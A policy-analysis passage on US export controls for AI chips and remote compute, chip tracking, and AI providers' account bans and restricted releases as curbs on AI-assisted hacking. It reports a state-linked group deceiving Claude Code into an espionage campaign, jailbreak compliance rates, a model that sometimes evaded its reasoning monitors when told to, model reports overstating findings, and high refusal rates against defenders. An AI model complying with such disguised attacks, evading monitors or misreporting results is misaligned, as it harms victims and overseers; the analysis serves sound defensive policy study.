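In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps. The rule was also meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

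Preventing attacks was part of the argument for the rule. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule's background discussion included a warning about malicious actors using AI for "sophisticated offensive cyber operations". But the rule let a customer buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, over 40 times as many as Wang and colleagues used to run 100 agents.

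On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS also issued guidance on cloud services. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), sellers should now treat it as a "red flag" if a cloud provider buying their chips trains AI models for companies based in China or another embargoed country. The red flag means that the customer might be working on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, uses for which BIS already restricted sales. A foreign company that trained models for these companies could be added to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

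The guidance on cloud services concerned training models, so a hacking group that rented chips to run an existing model would not have raised this red flag. But a seller who knew that the group worked for military intelligence would still have faced the older restrictions.

A year later, on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that Commerce had in effect made a new rule by telling its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule against anyone. An agency has to submit a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Commerce had not done so. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. BIS still did not enforce it, but exporters could not be sure that a later government would do the same, since violations remain punishable for five years.

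### Case-by-case sales to China

In January 2026 the administration also relaxed the controls on direct sales to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips. Under the new policy, set out in the Federal Register (2026), it considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A company based in China that wants the chips for a data centre elsewhere still faces a presumption of refusal.

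The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the seller's shipments of it to US customers. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The screening requirement covers inference as well as training, so on paper it applies to people who only run a model, but it depends on a Chinese company policing its own customers for the US government.

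By May 11, 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wang and colleagues' experiment ran 2.5 agents per chip. At that rate, Tencent's share alone could run 375,000 agents at once, over 500 times as many as attacked Hugging Face. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped these sales.

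### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS restricted renting chips remotely with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

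A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 · m · b

Here m is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million across all the chips these companies have access to, and National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are needed to exceed it.

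The next table compares the threshold with the hardware for the groups of agents described earlier.

| Use | H100s or H200s | Total TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 100 agents | 40 | 0.6 million | 5% |
| Group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face | 280 | 4.4 million | 37% |
| Largest cluster under the threshold | 757 | 12.0 million | Just under 100% |
| Training a large model | 60,000 | 950 million | 7,900% |

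A cluster just under the threshold could run roughly 1,900 to 3,000 agents at once. At the speeds assumed in the previous section, it would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for a model that poses a systemic risk. The rule therefore makes it difficult to train a leading model on rented chips but still allows customers to run one on a large scale.

The threshold appears to cover all of a data centre's customers from embargoed countries together, so an attacker may have to share the allowance with legitimate businesses. Data centres that share work over a network also count as one, but unconnected data centres each have their own allowance. A state that wanted to run 10,000 agents at once would need 2,500 to 4,000 chips, which it could rent from four to six unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

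BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. If both limits apply, a Chinese company that is the only restricted customer in a data centre with N H100s can use at most

min(N/2, 757)

of them without triggering either requirement. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, the older limit is stricter and allows 500. In one with 10,000, the older limit would allow 5,000 and the new one allows 757. The new rule therefore matters most for large data centres, where companies can train large models.

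Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The checks must cover a customer's owners, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid them by setting up a subsidiary in another country. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

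The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent more than 757 chips from an American data centre without triggering it. The identity checks that the government proposed in 2024 would have applied to such a customer but would not have limited how much it could rent.

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to regulate all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

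### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act is the law that BIS wanted. Existing law lets BIS control the export of an item, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. The Act would add remote access, so BIS could require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network and penalise anyone who allowed such use without one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Act is meant to cover some foreign use of computing in the United States, which the November rule does not reach.

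The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. The Act had not become law as of November 18. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Its supporters may get much of what they want through the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On December 4, Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other bills to it.

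- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It also covers remote access by Chinese AI companies to advanced chips in overseas data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make Commerce require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or of monitoring the stock.
- **The Match Act** concerns the machines that make chips. The US would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose controls on their companies' sales to China.

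Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. As of December 4, the defence bill had not passed, and congressional leaders had not published its final text.

Of the three, only the AI Overwatch Act deals with renting. If its provision becomes law, it would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis. It might also cover small rentals, depending on any threshold it sets. Eastland describes it as aimed at Chinese AI companies, which suggests that it was written with model developers in mind.

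### What a chip could reveal about its use

Once a chip has left the country, the seller usually has to take the buyer's word for where it is. One way to check is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than

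d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time between message and reply. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is less than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A dishonest owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but he cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if he can copy the chip's secret code to another device.

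Some form of tracking is already coming into use. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track where Nvidia's chips are. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called tracking chips untested and possibly infeasible. Nobody has published evidence of how well this software works when an owner tries to falsify a chip's location.

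Tracking every chip would help most against small diversions, which sample inspections tend to miss. Suppose inspectors check a random 1 percent of the chips in a country. If smugglers have taken 1,000 chips, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one missing. If smugglers have taken only 40, the chance is 33 percent:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Even a perfect tracking system, however, shows only where the chip is. It doesn't identify a remote user or reveal what he is doing.

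Other proposals would have the chip measure its own work. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three designs for counting the operations that a chip performs:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | The counters already in an H100 would report its use, and a licence would set a maximum | Engineers designed them for finding faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's basic software |
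| Many small locks | Thousands of tiny circuits would each check a usage allowance that falls as the chip works | The circuits lie exposed across the chip's surface |
| A guard processor | A second processor in a sealed case would watch everything entering and leaving the chip | If it fails, the whole control fails, and it may slow the chip |

The small locks would take up little space on a chip. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature, so a government could not rely on it for roughly 5 to 8 years. Chips already in use would not have the new circuits.

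A counter could show that a company had trained a larger model than it admitted, which would help with international agreements. It would not help identify an attack, because it would show only that the chip was running a model, as a cloud provider's measurements do. An allowance small enough to stop an attacker would also stop ordinary customers, as a low threshold would.

### Smuggling and offshore rental

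There is good evidence that chips and computing have leaked past the controls, but no reliable measure of how much. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned company China Telecom. In November 2026, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from companies outside China. Under such a limit, a data centre with 10,000 chips could still use 4,900 of them to serve Chinese customers.

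The best-known suspected case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. About a year later, on November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, which may restrict Megaspeed's future purchases.

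BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in 2026 and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the size of its enforcement team. The November rule also requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

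These measures are more likely to stop large diversions than small ones. A smuggler who supplies a model developer has to move thousands of chips and find a building with enough power for them, whereas the 40 chips needed to run a team of 100 agents fit in five servers.

An attacker in China may not need to smuggle chips, since some weaker ones are legal to buy. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these weaker chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Puri estimated that ten chips from 2017 are enough for most fraud and propaganda campaigns.

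### Which attackers the controls reach

The effect depends on where the attacker is based and how much computing he needs.

| Attacker | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| A state or company in an embargoed country that trains its own model | Substantial, though weakened by smuggling and home-made chips |
| A group in an embargoed country that runs thousands of agents for months | Some extra cost and delay |
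| A group in an embargoed country that needs a few dozen chips | Little or none |
| A criminal anywhere else | None, because he can buy or rent the chips lawfully |
| A thief with a stolen account | None |
| A developer's own agents | None |

The case for the controls is therefore strongest against states. A state that wants to attack thousands of networks at once has to take the chips from other uses. But attacks need so little computing that a government would probably give them priority. Running 1,000 agents takes at most about 400 chips, 0.3 percent of the number that Commerce approved for Tencent alone. A shortage severe enough to prevent this would first cripple a country's whole AI industry.

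Supporters also make broader claims. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, argues in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule will keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI. The claim about America's lead is easier to defend, because a country can fall behind in training the best models and still have more than enough chips for a group of hackers.

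A better argument is that the controls limit attacks indirectly, by slowing development of the models attackers use. Chinese developers made several of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a chip shortage delays the next such model by six months, criminals also have to wait for it, even in countries that the export rules do not mention. On AISI's simulated corporate network, better models helped more than extra tokens did, so such a delay could matter more than any limit on the number of agents.

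The length of the delay is unclear. Kimi K3, released three months after Claude Mythos Preview, also completed that network once, so Chinese developers were not far behind even after nearly four years of controls. But they could rent chips abroad for most of that time, and the November rule may slow them more than earlier rules did.

The controls could also weaken security. Export restrictions encourage China to make its own chips, over which the US has much less influence. Restricting lawful access in some countries can also increase demand for stolen access, as the market for stolen accounts shows. The controls on chips do nothing about models that already exist. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for exporting the parameters of some advanced models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026. Even with that control, BIS could not have recalled a model that people had already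 downloaded.

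## Withholding the model: account bans and restricted release

A model provider can stop serving its model at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a model that has been downloaded. When the provider closes an account, the customer loses both the model and the computing that runs it. The provider can also leave the account open and refuse only certain requests. How much either measure hinders an attacker depends on how soon he can get an equally good model elsewhere.

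### The espionage campaign of 2025

One of the best-documented bans followed a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, or one target in six if a handful means about five.

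Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage from them. The model's reports also listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

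The group had told Claude that it was doing security tests for legitimate companies, and many of its requests looked harmless on their own. Its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities.

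The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but could not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed access to those networks to other teams after the first break-ins, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The group also kept the software it had built to connect Claude to hacking tools, most of them open source, and could presumably have used it with another model. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it could not tell whether the group had switched. The warnings may therefore have helped the victims more than the bans did.

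### What a model provider can see

A cloud company normally cannot see what customers are using its chips for, but a model provider receives the customer's requests, the results of the agent's commands and the model's answers. This let Anthropic identify GTG-1002's targets, see which steps people had approved and notice that some of the model's findings were false.

Even the full text of a request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The customer may want to repair the code or attack somebody who uses it.

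A provider can learn more by following an account over time. This also makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying until the model complies. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten tries were independent and nothing else stopped the attacker, his chance of at least one success with Astra would still be

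1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

compared with more than 99 percent with Sol. OpenAI therefore monitors high-risk users across conversations, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that Astra writes before it acts, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. This matters most if the model itself acts against its instructions, because if a human attacker is directing it, the provider can still see the attacker's requests and the commands the model runs.

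### Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI decided to withhold the model's most advanced hacking functions from most customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

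Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version OpenAI released on September 3, 2026 can review and patch code but refuses to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), even as demonstrations. Only a small group of testers initially had full access. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

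Other defenders can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, which has two tiers. In November, OpenAI described the access to Astra as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | How Astra responds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Usual refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Usual refusals, although some other models refuse less |
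| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, after stronger checks | Fewer refusals |

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, which makes the account harder to take over with a stolen password. OpenAI may also ask what security work they want to do, and payment does not guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

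These checks can reveal more than a cloud provider's identity check, because OpenAI can compare a customer's stated plans with his requests to the model. They would be less useful against a dishonest employee of an approved security company, whose requests might look much like his normal work.

### The cost of refusing defenders

Defenders often need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, so a model that refuses to write exploits also hinders them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

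OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models completed advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, so approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference for defenders who needed help with such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent. OpenAI chose requests that involved particularly sensitive work, so these figures do not show how often Sol refuses ordinary defensive tasks.

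The same was true of Astra in a later test of exploits that work over a network. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra refused every task when used through Daybreak Blue, while the new GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and first offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, says some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

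Defenders without access to GPT-6 Cyber may be missing out on a lot of capability. ETV Bharat reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test system.

The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, or about $1,270 per exploit. Some flaws would cost far more to exploit, but an attacker may need only one exploit, and many attackers could pay several times the average. Keeping such a model away from attackers would therefore hinder them more than making computing somewhat more expensive would.

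OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these restrictions. Fortune reports that the company considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue. This gives it a reason to reduce refusals for paying customers and to emphasise how valuable the restricted functions are.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to the model underlying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while a smaller group of customers could use Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

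Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify such a broad measure.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it did so late the same day.

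#### Legal basis

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model for national security reasons. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description, which mentions only "national security authorities".

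In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. His main objection, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has great power over such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

The order is also hard to reconcile with the government's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules. Someone who used Fable 5 over the internet received its answers but not its parameters. The government may have a good legal argument for treating such access differently from renting a chip, but it did not publish one with the order.

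#### Effect

On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls completely on June 30, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks". Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

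The total withdrawal also shut out people using stolen accounts, whom identity checks would have missed. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order only to foreigners, American attackers would have kept their access, and so would a foreigner using an account stolen from an American company.

But attackers could use other models during those weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 remained on sale, and *The Kill Switch*, by scenarica, quotes Anthropic's assessment that the abilities in question were "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was right, the order did little to hinder attackers.

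#### Objections

Several critics argued that the order mainly hurt defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the requests behind the jailbreak were ones "normal defenders would ask". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, adds that the order angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the longer-term concern that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign products, even if those products are worse. If they do, the US government has less influence over the models they use. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI.

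Some people who favour government oversight also objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author had supported reviews of new models, criticises the government for using export controls ten days after it had chosen a voluntary system of review. Lau and colleagues report that four members of the House of Representatives asked for the order's legal basis, and that Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued the government.

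The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a broad failure would have been serious. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the government may have had a legitimate security concern but leaves open whether its response was misguided or disproportionate.

White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. OpenAI's results support the experts, since even Astra complied with some forbidden requests. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies. The government could have started with the access it allowed on June 26, which was more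 proportionate.

In late June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted US organisations. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models, but it agreed without an export order.

### How long withholding can last

Attackers can get around all these restrictions once an equally capable open-weight model is available. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July AISI found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

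Comparisons of individual models can suggest different lags between open and closed models. In May, Kimi K2.6 was only about level with GPT-5, which was then nine months old. But Kimi K3, released just three months after Claude Mythos Preview, could complete AISI's simulated corporate network. At Kimi K3's success rate of 1 in 10, an attacker would need about seven times as many attempts per success as with the best closed model. If each attempt cost $46, as with the open-weight GLM-5.2, a success would cost about $460, which is still cheap.

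If open-weight models match Astra four to seven months after its release, attackers will be able to download an equivalent between January and April 2027. The head start for defenders is

H = L − d,

where L is the time until an equivalent open-weight model appears and d is the time until defenders get full access to the closed one. OpenAI's first testers had almost the whole period. Daybreak Blue customers were still waiting in November, more than two months after the release, so their head start will be less than two months if L is four and less than five months if L is seven.

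Both estimates are for earlier models, so the lag could differ for Astra. Restricting the release may lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot copy abilities from answers that the public version refuses to give. A leak of the model's parameters would end the lag immediately.

A short withdrawal achieves much less than a restricted release. Even if no other model could have replaced Fable 5, the June order would have delayed attackers by only 18 days.

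### The hardware needed to run a public model

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot cut them off by closing an account, monitor their requests, or update the safeguards in their copy. The user can also remove those safeguards with a small amount of further training. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should develop their own hacking agents in controlled settings to find weaknesses before attackers do.

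One reply is that the attacker still needs the hardware, which for a trillion-parameter model means at least most of a server with eight H100s. The next table uses the earlier estimates of 2.5 to 4 agents per chip and $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour. For an operation like GTG-1002's, the assumed rates are two to five requests per second at the peak and one request per agent every 30 seconds.

| Operation | Agents at once | Chips | Rent per hour |
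|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 20–32 | 8 | $20–$32 |
| Campaign like GTG-1002's | 60–150 | 15–60 | $40–$240 |
| Attack on 10,000 networks at once | 10,000 | 2,500–4,000 | $6,300–$16,000 |

H100s may run fewer agents than this with a model that large, but even five times as many chips for a campaign like GTG-1002's would be at most 300. Ten days at the campaign's peak rate would then cost no more than about $290,000, which a state could easily pay.

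The reply is stronger for attacks on thousands of networks at once. Running 10,000 agents for a month would cost about $4.5 million to $11.5 million. That cost matters for the attacker Zhuo and colleagues have in mind, who wants to make money from many victims. But he too could spread the work over a longer time. At GLM-5.2's price, one full-length attempt at each of 1,000 networks would cost $46,000 in total, however long he took.

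The attacker may not need to rent chips either, because several companies sell the output of open-weight models. These companies can monitor requests and close accounts, as Anthropic can. But an attacker whose account is closed can look for another company that serves the same model, whereas GTG-1002 could not get Claude back by renting machines elsewhere.
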